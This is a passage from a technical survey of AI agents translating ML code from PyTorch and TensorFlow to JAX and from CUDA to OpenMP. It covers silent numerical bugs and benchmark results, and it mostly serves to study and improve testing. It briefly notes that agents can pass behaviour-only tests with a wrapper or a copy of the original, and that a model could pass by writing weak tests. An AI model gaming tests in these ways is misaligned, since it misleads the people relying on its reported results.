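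JAX has a setting that raises the precision of these multiplications. Using it during a comparison is worthwhile even if the finished program will run at the faster default. Otherwise the tester has to loosen the tolerance to allow for bfloat16 rounding, which also lets through errors such as the wrong GELU.

Integers cause a related problem because PyTorch stores them in 64 bits by default and JAX in 32. Adding two billion to two billion gives four billion in PyTorch, but in JAX the result exceeds the 32-bit range and wraps around to −294,967,296. A strict dtype check catches the change of format, but one that accepts any integer type misses it. A finiteness check also misses the error because integers can't be NaN.

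Libraries can also differ in how they convert between number formats. *The Sharp Bits*, JAX's page on its pitfalls, gives an example of converting the numbers 254 to 257 to bytes. NumPy, which many PyTorch programs use to prepare their data, returned 254, 255, 0, 1, while JAX returned 254, 255, 255, 255. A value check would not reveal this difference on image data whose values all fit into a byte.

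Running without a crash is weaker evidence of correct indexing in JAX than in PyTorch or NumPy. If a program asks for position 11 in a list of ten numbers, PyTorch and NumPy raise an error. JAX returns the last element, because code on an accelerator often can't raise errors. If the program writes to that position, JAX skips the write.

Suppose a candidate translation has an off-by-one error and reads positions 1 to 10 of a list instead of 0 to 9. In PyTorch, it would crash on the last read. In JAX, the last read returns the final element again, so if the list contains the numbers 0 to 9, the sum is 54 instead of 45. Comparing the sums reveals the error. The programmer can also set JAX to return NaN for positions outside the list, so that a finiteness check catches the error.

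The source and a correct candidate can also differ here, but only on invalid input. If a token's number exceeds the size of the vocabulary, the source stops, while the candidate continues with the vector of the last token in the table. Tests on valid text never reach this case, so the contract has to state whether the difference matters.

### Random numbers, modes and stale values

PyTorch draws random numbers from a hidden global state, which advances with every call. A JAX program must pass a *key* to each random function, and the same key always produces the same numbers. If a candidate translation reuses one key for two noise tensors, each has the right shape and range and looks random by itself, but the two are identical.

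The usual value check doesn't work here because the two libraries generate different random numbers even from the same seed. A tester can instead check that successive draws differ in the translated program, as they do in the source, or feed both programs the same recorded numbers. JAX can also raise an error when a key is reused, but only if the programmer turns on a debugging option.

*Dropout*, a common use of random numbers, sets a random share of a layer's values to zero during training and scales up the rest. At a rate of one half, a 4 becomes either 0 or 8. During evaluation, the model should leave values unchanged. A PyTorch program turns dropout off by calling `model.eval()`, and a Flax program does so by setting `deterministic=True`.

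The Flax migration guide explains that evaluation normally turns off dropout, but its sample code creates the evaluation model with `deterministic=False`, apparently by mistake. The same line keeps batch normalisation in training mode. An agent that copied this line would produce an evaluation report with all the expected fields but somewhat wrong scores. Running the evaluation twice on the same data should reveal the dropout, because the candidate's scores would change between runs while the source's would not. But if the candidate starts each run from the same random key, its scores will also repeat, and the remaining check is to compare them with the source's.

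Compiled functions can keep using old values. JAX compiles a function on the first call and reuses the compiled version for later inputs of the same type and shape. In an example from JAX, a function adds a global variable *g* to its input. When *g* is 0, the input 4 gives 4. The program then sets *g* to 10, but the input 5 still gives 5, where ordinary Python would return 15. A training program that keeps its learning rate in such a variable could go on using the initial rate after the code has lowered it, though its first step would match the source. A test can expose the error only if it changes the variable between two calls and keeps the input's shape the same, because a new shape makes JAX recompile the function and read the current value.

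Some candidate translations compute an update but don't store it. In PyTorch, `x[0] = 123` changes the tensor `x`. JAX arrays can't be changed in place, so the same line raises an error, and its replacement, `x.at[0].set(123)`, returns a new array. If the translation doesn't assign that array back to `x`, then `x` keeps its shape, dtype and old values.

A subtler error can occur when two names refer to the same array. In NumPy and PyTorch, adding 10 in place through one name also changes the values read through the other. In JAX, the other name still refers to the old values. A test can catch these errors by comparing the stored state after an update as well as the function's return value.

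### Gradients that stop

PyTorch's *detach* and JAX's *stop_gradient* treat part of a calculation as a constant when computing gradients. Many programs need this, for example to keep one model fixed while another learns from it. These functions never change the forward pass, the calculation from input to loss, so a candidate translation that adds or omits one still returns the right outputs and loss.

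With a single weight *w* = 3, a loss of *w* × *w* equals 9 and its gradient is 2*w* = 6. If the candidate treats the second *w* as a constant, the loss is still 9, but the gradient is 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the source moves the weight to 2.4 and the candidate moves it to 2.7, so the next losses are 5.76 and 7.29. Comparing either the gradients or the losses after one step exposes the error.

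If the candidate translation blocks every gradient path to a weight, the weight's gradient is zero and the weight never changes. A check that the gradient exists, has the right shape and is finite will pass. In a large model, training still updates the other weights, so the loss may still fall.

### Placeholders and ignored options

A translator that fails to convert a function may leave a *placeholder*, such as a function that returns zeros of the right shape. Many networks add a function's output to its input, computing *x* + *f*(*x*). If *f* returns zeros, the layer outputs *x* unchanged, and the rest of the model receives plausible numbers. The damage is even harder to see when the placeholder is an extra loss term that always returns 0.

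Comparing the translated function's output with the source's normally exposes a placeholder at once, unless the source function also starts by returning zeros. Some training methods set the last weights of a new branch to zero so that the branch has no effect at first. A placeholder for such a branch matches the source before training, and their outputs differ only after training changes the branch's weights.

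In a related kind of error, the function exists but ignores one of its settings. Zhan and colleagues found several of these when they compared current versions of vLLM and Transformers. GPT-2 has an option that controls whether the model scales its attention weights, and some of the faster attention routines ignored it. Since that option is on by default, only a test that turned it off could reveal the difference. Another error occurred without any unusual settings. vLLM had left out the extra scaling that the first version of Alibaba's Qwen model applies to inputs longer than its basic context window, so every comparison on shorter texts would have passed.

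### How common these errors are

Nobody seems to have measured how often each mechanism occurs across translations in general. The existing collections are small and were built for other purposes.

Zhan and colleagues tested Emerge, a tool that compares two implementations of the same model, on 13 known bugs from code that people wrote and reviewed. Seven of the 13 involve rotary embeddings or the tables that store them. Four concern how the program splits, loads or matches up weights. The other two are the GELU mix-up and a limit on how far back the model can attend. Emerge found 10 of the 13, along with eight bugs that were new to the developers. In seven of those eight, one implementation ignored a setting or left out a step. The two lists differ partly because people reported the 13 after noticing a problem, while Emerge found the eight by searching, including under unusual settings.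 Ignored options may therefore be more common than bug reports suggest.

*T2J* (Phan, Vu and Jannesari, 2025) gives a larger count of errors, for translations by a language model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, converted 20 PyTorch programs to JAX, and two developers fixed 163 errors to make the results give the same output as the source. Seventeen of the errors were placeholders or incomplete functions, six were mistakes with random keys in training code, and two were errors in tensor dimensions. Many of the 163 stopped the program with an error message, so the count can't be used as a rate of silent errors. Current models also make far fewer elementary mistakes.

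Liang and colleagues, at Google, measured how many well-formed translations had wrong values, but not what caused the errors. A language model converted 11 neural-network modules from PyTorch to JAX. It had detailed instructions and could repair its code after error messages, but it had no output from the source to compare with. Eight of the 11 modules compiled, six returned the right shapes, and three also matched the source's numbers. Without the repair step, four returned the right shapes and two of those matched the numbers, so half of the well-formed modules had wrong values with or without repair.

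The outputs could differ by at most 0.0000001, which is less than the gap between neighbouring float32 numbers just above 1, so some of the three failures might be only rounding differences. But when the model could also use worked examples and the source's recorded outputs, it met the same standard on 10 of the 11 modules, so rounding is unlikely to explain all three.

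## Moving machine-learning code from PyTorch to JAX

Besides the layers and functions described in the previous section, a training program has code that prepares data, computes a loss, updates the weights and repeats these steps many times. Several groups have used language models to convert all or part of such programs and compared the results with the source. The largest of these tests cover three common ways of training a language model.

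### Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO

In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), a model learns from example answers by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct token. If the correct tokens in a two-token answer get probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, the loss is (0.693 + 1.386)/2 = 1.040.

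*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected. The program compares the model with a frozen copy, the *reference model*. Let *m* be the rise in the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference model, minus the rise for the rejected answer. The loss for the pair is

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}},$$

where β is a constant, often 0.1. If *m* is 5, for example, the loss is 0.474.

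When DPO training starts from the reference model, *m* is 0 for every pair, and the loss is ln 2 (0.693) whatever the model computes. A candidate with faulty attention layers starts at the same loss as the source because its reference copy has the same fault. The candidate would therefore pass a value check that compares only the first loss, but comparing the log-probabilities would expose the fault.

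*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and a second model or a fixed rule gives them a reward. An extra output, the *value*, predicts the reward, and the *advantage* *A* measures how much better a choice turned out than predicted. If *r* is the new probability of a choice divided by its old probability, the loss for that choice is

$$-\min\big(rA,\ \operatorname{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big).$$

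The clip function limits the probability ratio *r* to a narrow range around 1, which removes the incentive to change a probability too far in one round. A separate loss trains the value function. Before the first update, *r* is 1, so the loss for each choice is −*A*, the negative of its advantage. Many programs shift the advantages to have a mean of zero. The average loss then starts at 0 for both correct and incorrect translations, although their gradients differ.

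### Forty-five training programs

Song and colleagues' benchmark, T2J-Bench, has 45 source programs that combine these three methods with 15 families of open models, all with fewer than seven billion parameters. The programs follow the layout of LLaMA-Factory, a widely used open-source toolkit for fine-tuning.

Eight systems attempted the conversions. Six were language models run in the same agent software, so only the model differed among them, and the other two were the coding agents Codex and Claude Code. The instructions did not include the evaluator's code, test inputs or thresholds. Song and colleagues evaluated 355 attempts in all.

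The evaluator works in three stages, and a candidate reaches each stage only by passing the one before:

| Stage | What the evaluator compares |
|---|---|
| Spec | names and shapes of the parameters, fields of a data batch, functions that other code can call |
| Numeric | outputs, losses and gradients on fixed batches; also log-probabilities for DPO, and log-probabilities, values and advantages for PPO |
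| Behavioral | learning-rate schedules and losses over a few training steps with a fixed seed; for SFT, also generated text |

For PPO, the evaluator supplies fixed rewards, so that a difference in the results can't come from a different reward. The best system passed the full contract on 28.9 percent of the tasks at its first attempt:

| System | Passed Numeric (of 45) | Full passes: SFT, DPO, PPO (of 15 each) | Full pass rate, first attempt | Full pass rate, up to three attempts |
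|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 | 4, 6, 3 | 28.9% | 46.7% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 18 | 3, 9, 0 | 26.7% | 42.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 12 | 1, 7, 2 | 22.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 3, 4, 3 | 22.2% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 1, 4, 1 | 13.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2, 2, 1 | 11.1% | 26.7% |
| GLM 5 | 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |

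Across the eight systems, 254 candidates passed Spec, 78 of those passed Numeric, and 59 of those passed Behavioral. Most well-formed candidates therefore failed when the evaluator ran them and compared numbers. Claude Code had the highest Spec rate, 91.1 percent, but fewer than half of its well-formed candidates passed Numeric. Qwen3 Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, produced 24 well-formed candidates, and none passed Numeric. With up to three attempts, it produced well-formed candidates for 36 of the 45 tasks, but still none passed.

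The 19 candidates that failed only at the Behavioral stage matched the source on single batches, including gradients, but diverged over a few training steps or in the text they generated. They were about a quarter of the candidates that passed the Numeric stage. A developer who compared one forward and backward pass would have accepted them.

DPO conversions succeeded most often, with 33 of the 59 full passes, against 16 for SFT and 10 for PPO. SFT's second place is surprising because its loss is the simplest of the three. One possible reason is the extra check on generated text, which in effect requires the candidate to produce exactly the same tokens as the source. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too, so correct SFT candidates may have failed. Even if all 19 Behavioral failures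 were correct SFT candidates, SFT would rise only to 35 passes, about level with DPO.

### Errors in individual conversions

Some failures came from structural details. Fine-tuning programs often use *LoRA*, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices, called adapters, instead. In a PPO conversion of Llama 3, Codex attached adapters to the part of the model that predicts the value, where the source has none. The candidate therefore had extra parameters and lacked one that the source has, and Spec rejected it. In a conversion of LLaVA-NeXT, a model that also takes images, the program crashed because the loss function received 55 predictions and 7 targets.

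Other candidates ran but returned wrong numbers. In a DPO conversion of StarCoder2, a model for writing code, the log-probabilities differed from the source's by 15.2 on average, or a factor of about four million in probability.

The loss with the opposite sign, mentioned earlier, came from Claude Code's PPO conversion of StarCoder2. Reversing the sign of the whole loss also reverses the gradients, so training increases the loss that the source reduces. In the earlier example, with a weight *w* = 3, a loss of *w*² and a learning rate of 0.1, the source moves the weight to 2.4, and a candidate with the sign reversed moves it to 3.6. Reversing the sign doesn't change the length of the gradient, but in the StarCoder2 conversion the candidate's gradient length differed from the source's by more than 50, so the candidate must have had at least one other error.

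### A wrapper around the original model

Song and colleagues' description of the benchmark allows native JAX code, but the prompts for all three methods call for a wrapper around the original PyTorch model, which is a narrower task than converting the program to JAX. The SFT prompt includes the instruction "Do not rewrite the model in native JAX/Flax." A wrapper accepts JAX arrays, converts them to PyTorch tensors, runs the original model and converts the results back.

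Many of the errors arose in this exchange. PyTorch programs start the gradient calculation by calling a tensor's `backward` method. JAX arrays don't have this method, so a conversion of the Falcon model crashed. A wrapper for StarCoder2 failed because one of its conversion steps did not support bfloat16. In a wrapper for a Mistral model, the data was on a different GPU from the one the program expected.

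A correct wrapper avoids most of the errors described in the previous section because it runs the same PyTorch layers as the source, with the same ε in layer normalisation, the same form of GELU and the same order of weights. If its outputs are wrong, the cause is probably how it loads the weights, passes in the data, computes the loss or labels the results. The low pass rates therefore mostly measure how well agents reproduce an interface and the calculations around a model. They provide little evidence of how well agents translate the model's own mathematics.

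### The benchmark without PyTorch

A wrapper is also the easiest way to pass a test that compares only behaviour. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in migration benchmarks generally, where agents can pass the tests by copying the original implementation instead of migrating it. Its benchmark of 20 whole-repository migrations therefore begins with an audit of whether the migration took place.

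A revised version of the benchmark by Song and colleagues rules out wrappers by testing the JAX program where PyTorch isn't installed. The agent works on a machine with a GPU and network access. It has the source program and the model's published weights, and it may run PyTorch as often as it likes. The evaluator then moves the finished program to an offline environment, where a program that tries to import PyTorch fails and scores zero.

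The revised benchmark has 63 tasks. In 45 of them, the agent converts a LoRA training program of about 4,000 lines, again for 15 model families and three methods. The other 18 are new and concern *serving*, which means running a trained model for users. Their source is a simplified engine of about 1,500 lines based on vLLM. The engine keeps a *key–value cache* of intermediate results for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The PyTorch code overwrites the cache in place, but a JAX program has to return an updated cache and pass it to the next step. A candidate that doesn't do this makes the mistake described earlier of computing an update without storing it.

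The serving tasks come in three forms. In the simplest, the engine continues one text at a time. In the second, it handles several requests of different lengths together. In the third, it processes long inputs in pieces and reuses its work when two inputs begin with the same text.

The evaluator's checks range from single modules to complete runs. For a training task, it runs the candidate's own training code and measures the resulting model's loss on held-out data. Repeated runs of the PyTorch source show how much this loss normally varies, and the candidate gets full marks if its loss stays within that variation. Each comparison is scored from 0 to 1. A task's score is the share of Spec checks passed multiplied by a weighted average of the Numeric and Behavioral scores. For example, a candidate that passes 90 percent of the Spec checks and has a weighted average of 0.8 scores 0.72.

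The table shows the averages over three runs for some of the 20 combinations of model and agent software:

| Model and agent software | Score | Spec | Numeric | Behavioral | Training tasks | Serving tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 0.676 | 0.927 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.747 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 0.649 | 0.924 | 0.618 | 0.728 | 0.725 | 0.457 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenCode | 0.526 | 0.883 | 0.592 | 0.535 | 0.595 | 0.351 |
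| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 0.472 | 0.760 | 0.467 | 0.554 | 0.390 | 0.677 |
| GLM 5.2 in OpenCode | 0.470 | 0.732 | 0.495 | 0.544 | 0.491 | 0.418 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenCode | 0.361 | 0.633 | 0.423 | 0.381 | 0.448 | 0.144 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Gemini CLI | 0.087 | 0.324 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.069 | 0.131 |
| Known-good JAX solution | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 0.997 |

The best of the 20 combinations scores 0.676, and a method that gives the agent structured feedback from the running source raises the best result to 0.723. The agent software makes a large difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 0.361 with the open-source agent OpenCode and 0.087 with Google's own Gemini CLI, where it often fails the structural checks. The ranking of models also depends on the task. Opus 5 is far better than Sonnet 5 at converting training programs but worse at converting serving engines.

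Scores are again much higher for form than for values, with the best combination getting 0.927 on Spec and 0.670 on Numeric. A crash or a NaN counts as 0, so a Numeric score of 0.670 could come from a program that agrees perfectly on two thirds of the checks and crashes on the rest. It doesn't mean that the numbers are typically off by a third.

A count of the failures gives a better idea of what happened. For Claude Code with Opus 5, the average numbers of tasks with each kind of failure were:

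| Failure | Tasks (of 63) |
|---|---|
| Generated text or key–value cache differs | 29.7 |
| Parameter names or structure differ | 28.7 |
| Tensors specific to SFT, DPO or PPO differ | 17.0 |
| A required result is missing | 13.3 |
| Fields of the data batch differ | 7.7 |
| A tensor has the wrong shape | 7.3 |
| The program does not support the number format | 5.3 |
| Outputs or loss of a single run differ | 2.7 |
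| Gradients differ | 1.7 |

A task can appear in several rows of the table. Three other kinds of error each occurred in fewer than two tasks. The model's basic outputs were wrong in fewer than three tasks on average, so this agent seems to translate the network itself quite reliably. It has more trouble with the calculations for a particular training method and with behaviour over many steps. The low counts at the bottom may somewhat understate the errors, because the table leaves out checks that an earlier crash prevented.

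PPO is the hardest method here too. Claude Code with Opus 5 scores 0.854 on SFT tasks, 0.784 on DPO and 0.538 on PPO. SFT now ranks first, which is consistent with the suspicion about the exact-text check, because the revised evaluator compares next-token probabilities instead of requiring identical tokens. But the tasks and the model also changed, so the new order doesn't confirm the suspicion.

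Additional rounds of editing did not reliably improve the translations. When OpenCode with Opus 5 continued for a second round, 7 of the 63 candidates improved, 34 stayed about the same and 22 got worse. The average fell from 0.676 to 0.628, and was about 0.60 after a third round. Evidently, an agent that keeps editing without a good comparison to the source can damage code that already worked.

For models that take images, the benchmark doesn't trace the image's effect all the way to the predicted words, and for the one model that takes sound, it checks only that the audio part exists. The developers also tested their checks by planting bugs in the known-good serving solution, and 16 percent of the checks didn't detect any of them.

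### Why the two versions' scores can't be compared

The 28.9 percent from the first version and the 67.6 percent from the second measure different things, so the difference between them does not show how much agents improved. The first is the share of tasks on which a candidate passed everything, and the second is an average degree of similarity. A system could score 0.676 on each of the 63 tasks without converting any program perfectly. Even the known-good solution, which averages 0.980, strictly passes every check on only 52 of the 63 tasks, or 83 percent.

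The two versions also have incompatible requirements. A wrapper that follows the first version's instructions would score zero in the second because it needs PyTorch. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 13.3 percent of the tasks in the first version and scored 0.064 with OpenCode in the second. This doesn't mean that the model got worse, because in the second version it had to rewrite the network in JAX, which it had been instructed to avoid in the first. Stronger models than those in either version have since come out, so the scores describe an earlier generation of agents.

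A related test goes in the other direction. One of the tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) is to port a JAX model for controlling robots, which turns images and instructions into actions, to PyTorch. The evaluator compares the structure, the values layer by layer, the loss and the sampled actions. Speed counts only if all of these agree, and the score is then

$$\exp\left(1-\frac{\text{candidate's time}}{\text{baseline's time}}\right).$$

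A correct port that is as fast as the baseline scores 1, and one that takes twice as long scores 0.37. A fast port that produces wrong values scores 0. Ranking correctness above speed matters because an agent can easily make a program faster by leaving something out.

### Modules with and without the source's outputs

Song and colleagues' results show how often conversions fail. Liang and colleagues tested what helps, on a much smaller scale. They used nine short operations, such as gradient clipping and several loss functions, and the 11 neural-network modules mentioned in the previous section. For the modules, four set-ups gave these results:

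| Set-up | Runs | Right shapes | Right values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 18% | 18% | 9% |
| Detailed instructions | 36% | 36% | 18% |
| Detailed instructions and self-debugging | 73% | 55% | 27% |
| The same, plus worked examples and the source's recorded outputs | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Self-debugging, the repair step described earlier, doubled the share of modules that ran, but only one more module produced the right values. The model can use an error message to work out why a program stopped, but not to detect wrong values in a calculation that finished. Liang and colleagues write that self-debugging without the source's outputs creates "a false sense of success".

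In the last set-up, a script first runs the PyTorch module on random inputs and saves its weights, inputs and outputs. The language model then writes tests that load this data, and after each failure it receives the numerical differences as well as the error messages. Since a model could pass by writing weak tests, the researchers evaluated the final results with separate, human-written tests.

Self-debugging alone produced the right values for eight of the nine short operations, and the full set-up did so for all nine. The source code's outputs seem to matter most for code with many parts that can be inconsistent with each other.

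With only 11 modules, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 6 to 61 percent, and ten successes with 59 to 99.8 percent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, but its size is uncertain. The last set-up introduced the worked examples and the recorded outputs together, so their separate contributions are unknown.

The choice of examples can matter too. Liang and colleagues first gave the model fragments of MaxText, Google's JAX code for training language models. These contained instructions for dividing work among many chips, which distracted the model and led it to use more functions that don't exist.

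The researchers then applied the full method to ten complete repositories. Human experts ran the tool, guided it with one or two small edits and judged the results. Four repositories reached 100 percent numerical equivalence, among them the speech recogniser Whisper and the language model T5. Four more scored between 86 and 96.5 percent. Meta's image-analysis models SAM and DETR scored lowest, at 80 and 57 percent, even though the tool had converted all of DETR's code. The percentages are presumably the share of modules that matched. If so, a repository can score well and still give wrong final results, because one wrong module passes its errors on to the next.

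The experts also rated the code's readability from 1 to 5. T5 got the lowest rating, 3.75, although all its values were right, while SAM got 4.8 although a fifth of its values were wrong. A reviewer who judged correctness by readability would have been misled about both.

### How many repairs a translation needs

Phan and colleagues measured quality by the number of fixes. Two developers made 163 fixes to GPT-4o-mini's 20 translations. One program needed 32 of them, while half of the programs needed five or fewer. The developers found 51 errors in model definitions, 32 in training loops, 18 in JAX-specific functions and 12 in losses or gradients.

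Some of these errors were very simple. In a network that takes images of 28 by 28 pixels, the model created a weight matrix of shape (10, 784) instead of the required (784, 10). The program stops at the first multiplication, so the failure is obvious.

Translations by GPT-4o, a larger model, needed only 61 fixes. GPT-4o-mini also improved when its prompt included the errors and fixes from the other 19 programs, and the number of fixes fell from 163 to 87. Keeping a record of past errors evidently makes the next program easier to translate. A later version of this work by Phan, Vu and colleagues, *Learning Bug Context for PyTorch-to-JAX Translation with LLMs*, reports a gain of up to 20 percent on a score the team devised. Their method is called T2J, but it is a separate project from T2J-Bench.

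Phan and colleagues also tested whether an automatic score could replace the developers. One score, CodeBLEU, measures how much a translation overlaps with a correct version in wording and structure. For others, GPT-4o rated the code's usefulness and correctness. A good score should have a strong negative correlation with the number of repairs a translation needs. The correlations were all weakly positive, between 0.04 and 0.29. With 20 programs, such values are hard to distinguish from no relationship.

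The researchers' second test used 100 programs from GitHub. Many of these could not run, so the researchers used GPT-4o's translations as the standard of correctness and scored the results automatically. GPT-4o's translations of the first 20 programs had needed 61 fixes, which limits what can be learned from this test.

### Production models at Google

Google is moving thousands of models from TensorFlow, its older machine-learning library, to JAX. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration from TensorFlow to JAX* (Nikolov, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this work in which one agent plans the migration, another divides the plan into steps, and a third writes the code.

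Differences in default values also cause trouble here. A *leaky ReLU* leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small slope. The default slope is 0.3 in Keras, TensorFlow's library of layers, and 0.01 in JAX, so an input of −2 gives −0.6 in Keras and −0.02 in JAX. In batch normalisation, the default ε is 0.001 in Keras and 0.00001 in Flax.

Nikolov and colleagues' published example of migrated code sets both values correctly but computes the penalty added to the loss incorrectly. In the TensorFlow source, this penalty is 0.0001 times the sum of the squares of one layer's weight matrix. The JAX version sums the squares of all the trainable parameters, including biases and the scale factors of batch normalisation, and then halves the sum.

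Suppose the layer has 64 inputs and 64 outputs. With Keras's usual random starting weights, the squares in the matrix add up to about 64. The 64 scale factors all start at 1, so their squares also add up to 64, and the biases start at 0. The two penalties are then

$$0.0001\times 64=0.0064\quad\text{and}\quad 0.0001\times\tfrac{1}{2}(64+64)=0.0064.$$

The two mistakes happen to cancel in the loss before training, so comparing losses at that point would not reveal the error. Comparing gradients would, because the penalty's gradient for each weight in the matrix is half what it should be.

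The researchers tested the system by having it migrate six models from YouTube more than ten times each, using Gemini 3 Pro. They also tested the system without its YouTube-specific guidance, and a single agent with and without guidance. All the migrated code compiled. To check its contents, people wrote a checklist for each model, with items such as the type of loss or the normalisation of user data. A language model then looked for these items in the JAX code without seeing the TensorFlow source.

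Average checklist scores ranged from 9 to 95 percent. On the largest model, a single agent without guidance included 9 percent of the items, while the full system included 65 percent. Across all six models, the averages were 40 and 78 percent. The single agent usually built the right network but left out losses, evaluation metrics or the weighting of examples. Compilation could not distinguish these versions because all of them compiled.

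A checklist can't detect most of the errors discussed so far. A judge that looks for a leaky ReLU will find one whether its slope is 0.3 or 0.01. Nikolov and colleagues acknowledge that a "perfect checklist score does not guarantee correctness". They had compared values for an earlier set of open-source models, but chose not to make this the main measure for the YouTube models because the tests would have had to fix every name and function signature in advance, and copying the weights between the libraries can be as hard as the migration. They also expected even correct code to produce small numerical differences. They instead told the coding agents to write and run their own comparisons. These often found wrong types or shapes, even when they did not establish full agreement.

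The agents saved experts a lot of time on production models. For one model, an expert needed about 2 hours to review and fix the agents' code, while migrating it by hand took 16. For a larger one, review and fixes took 5 hours, compared with 32 by hand. Rogers and Ranganathan (2026) describe a sixfold speed-up in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, Google's announcement of the work. For small open-source models, however, experts estimated a speed-up of only 1.7 times, because reading the generated code took up much of the time.

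The hours for the two production models were counted only until each model could train with equal quality. Many of the migrated models had not yet gone into use, and Nikolov and colleagues did not account for subtle errors that might appear in use. A mistake such as the halved penalty does not stop training, so the time spent finding it may come after the counted hours and be left out of the measured saving.

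## Moving GPU and scientific code

Scientific programs often outlast the hardware they were written for, so laboratories regularly have to move them to new machines. The heaviest calculations usually take place in *kernels*, self-contained functions that a graphics chip (GPU) runs in thousands of parallel threads. *CUDA*, NVIDIA's platform for writing kernels in an extended form of C++, supports only NVIDIA GPUs. With *OpenMP*, a programmer instead adds directives to ordinary C, C++ or Fortran loops, and the compiler divides the work among processor cores or sends it to a GPU.

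A CUDA thread typically uses its own number to select the data it handles. In OpenMP, a loop usually does this, so a translator has to rebuild the link between threads and data. If the link is wrong, the output array still has the right size, but some entries are wrong or missing.

### Sixteen applications from CUDA to OpenMP

*Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) tested CUDA-to-OpenMP translations of 16 applications from seven fields, including physics, computer vision and neuroscience. It used three small open models, with 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, that were given extra training for this task. The training data included kernels from HeCBench, the public collection that also supplied the 16 applications, so a model might reproduce a memorised answer.

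Kaizen first rewrites each source program without changing what it computes, to make memorised answers less useful. It uses 15 kinds of edit, including adding unused variables or unreachable code, renaming variables, and inserting comments that contradict the code. This is a form of *metamorphic testing*, in which a tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Here the input is a program and the edit should have no effect, so a model that can translate the original should also be able to translate every variant.

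The model translates only the kernel, and Kaizen puts the translated kernel into a human-written OpenMP version of the application. If the application then gives wrong results, the translated kernel is the likely cause.

Kaizen next runs the source and the candidate on the same generated inputs. It uses *grammar-based input generation*, in which a description of valid input guides the choice, so that the program doesn't reject most of the inputs. Kaizen tries extreme values, random values and altered versions of earlier inputs, and it favours inputs that reach code no earlier input has run. It checks the results with each application's own verification routine and tolerance. A candidate counts as correct only if it passes on every input.

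Ludwig and colleagues tested 1,583 program variants in this way. Some of the results were:

| Application | Base model | Compiled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross product of tensors | CodeLlama 13B | 100% | 100% |
| Interpolation of geographic data | HPC-Coder 6.7B | 99% | 100% |
| Interpolation of geographic data | CodeLlama 13B | 99% | 47% |
| Winograd convolution (a fast method for image networks) | CodeLlama 13B | 94% | 0% |
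| Neuron simulation | CodeLlama 13B | 100% | 0% |

On the geographic application, the two models' translations compiled equally often, but one model's were always correct and the other's were wrong more than half the time. The zero scores are harder to interpret. All 393 variants of the neuron simulation are near copies of one program, so they amount to one hard case rather than 393 independent failures. Some generated inputs also made the original neuron program fail its own verification while the translation passed, and these inputs may have counted against faithful translations. Ludwig and colleagues report no such problem for the Winograd convolution.

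The models are also far weaker than current coding agents, and they had no chance to repair their code. When they had to translate 47 whole programs instead of single kernels, the best of the three fine-tuned models compiled 28 percent and got 15 percent right. The rates therefore say little about today's systems, but the errors that survived compilation are still instructive. Ludwig and colleagues sorted them into six kinds:

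| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| A missing intermediate value | The geographic program should use a normalised ratio, but the candidate uses the raw number |
| A CUDA guarantee that OpenMP lacks | The candidate relies on a fixed number of threads, and OpenMP may start fewer, which leaves gaps in the output |
| A wrong loop bound | The candidate fills 128 columns, the number of threads, although the data has 768 |
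| A missing statement | The neuron program no longer counts down a waiting time |
| Shared memory in the wrong place | One thread adds up partial sums that it may not be able to see |
| Several indices merged into one | The Winograd program computes only the positions where row and column number are equal |

None of these errors showed up on the developers' own test inputs. The loop bound error, for example, would go unnoticed in a test with exactly 128 columns, because the number of threads equals the number of columns and the candidate fills the whole array. With 768 columns, it leaves out 640.

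### A missing line in a neuron simulation

The neuron program simulates *leaky integrate-and-fire* neurons. Each neuron's voltage rises with its input and gradually leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and then can't fire again for a short *refractory period*. The program stores the time left in this period and subtracts the time step, 0.1, from it at every step with the line `ref_time -= dt`.

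In one variant, Kaizen had added two unused variables just above this line. The CodeLlama model removed them, which was harmless, but it removed the line below them as well. In a simplified version of the simulation, suppose a neuron has just fired and has to wait 0.3 time units:

| After step | Time left in the source | Time left in the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
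| 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 |

After three steps the neuron in the source can respond to its input again, while the one in the candidate is still waiting. The candidate nevertheless passed on all three of the developers' test inputs:

| Input (neurons per group, groups, steps) | Total neurons | Chosen by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 10 | 10,000 | developers | match |
| 1000, 100, 10 | 100,000 | developers | match |
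| 500, 1000, 50 | 500,000 | developers | match |
| 10, 128, 1 | 1,280 | Kaizen | mismatch at neuron 0 |
| 2048, 200, 200 | 409,600 | Kaizen | mismatch at neuron 2192 |

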